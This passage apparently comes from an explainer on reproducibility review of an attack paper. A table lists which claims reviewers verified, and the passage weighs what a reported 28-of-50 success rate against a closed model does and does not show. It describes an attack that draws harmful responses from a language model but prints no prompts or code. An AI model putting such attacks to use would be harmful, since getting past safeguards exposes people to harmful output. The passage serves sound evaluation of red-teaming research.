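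| Question | Who has checked | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the total match the scores? | Both reviewers | Recalculate it |
| Does the attack code run? | Both reviewers | Run it on an open-weight model |
| Did these prompts work on the closed model? | Both reviewers, on the stated dates | Ask for access to the prompts |
| Were the responses harmful? | Both reviewers | Rely on their reading |
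| Does the attack work on other requests? | Nobody | Test the public code on new requests |

A reader can conclude that people outside the team made the attack work on 28 of these 50 requests, against a named version of the model on known dates. The comparison with the unmodified requests makes it very likely that the attack, rather than the model's ordinary behavior, produced most of the successes. The reader has to trust the judgment of two anonymous reviewers that the responses were harmful. The badge doesn't establish a general success rate of 56%, because nobody tested the attack on other requests.
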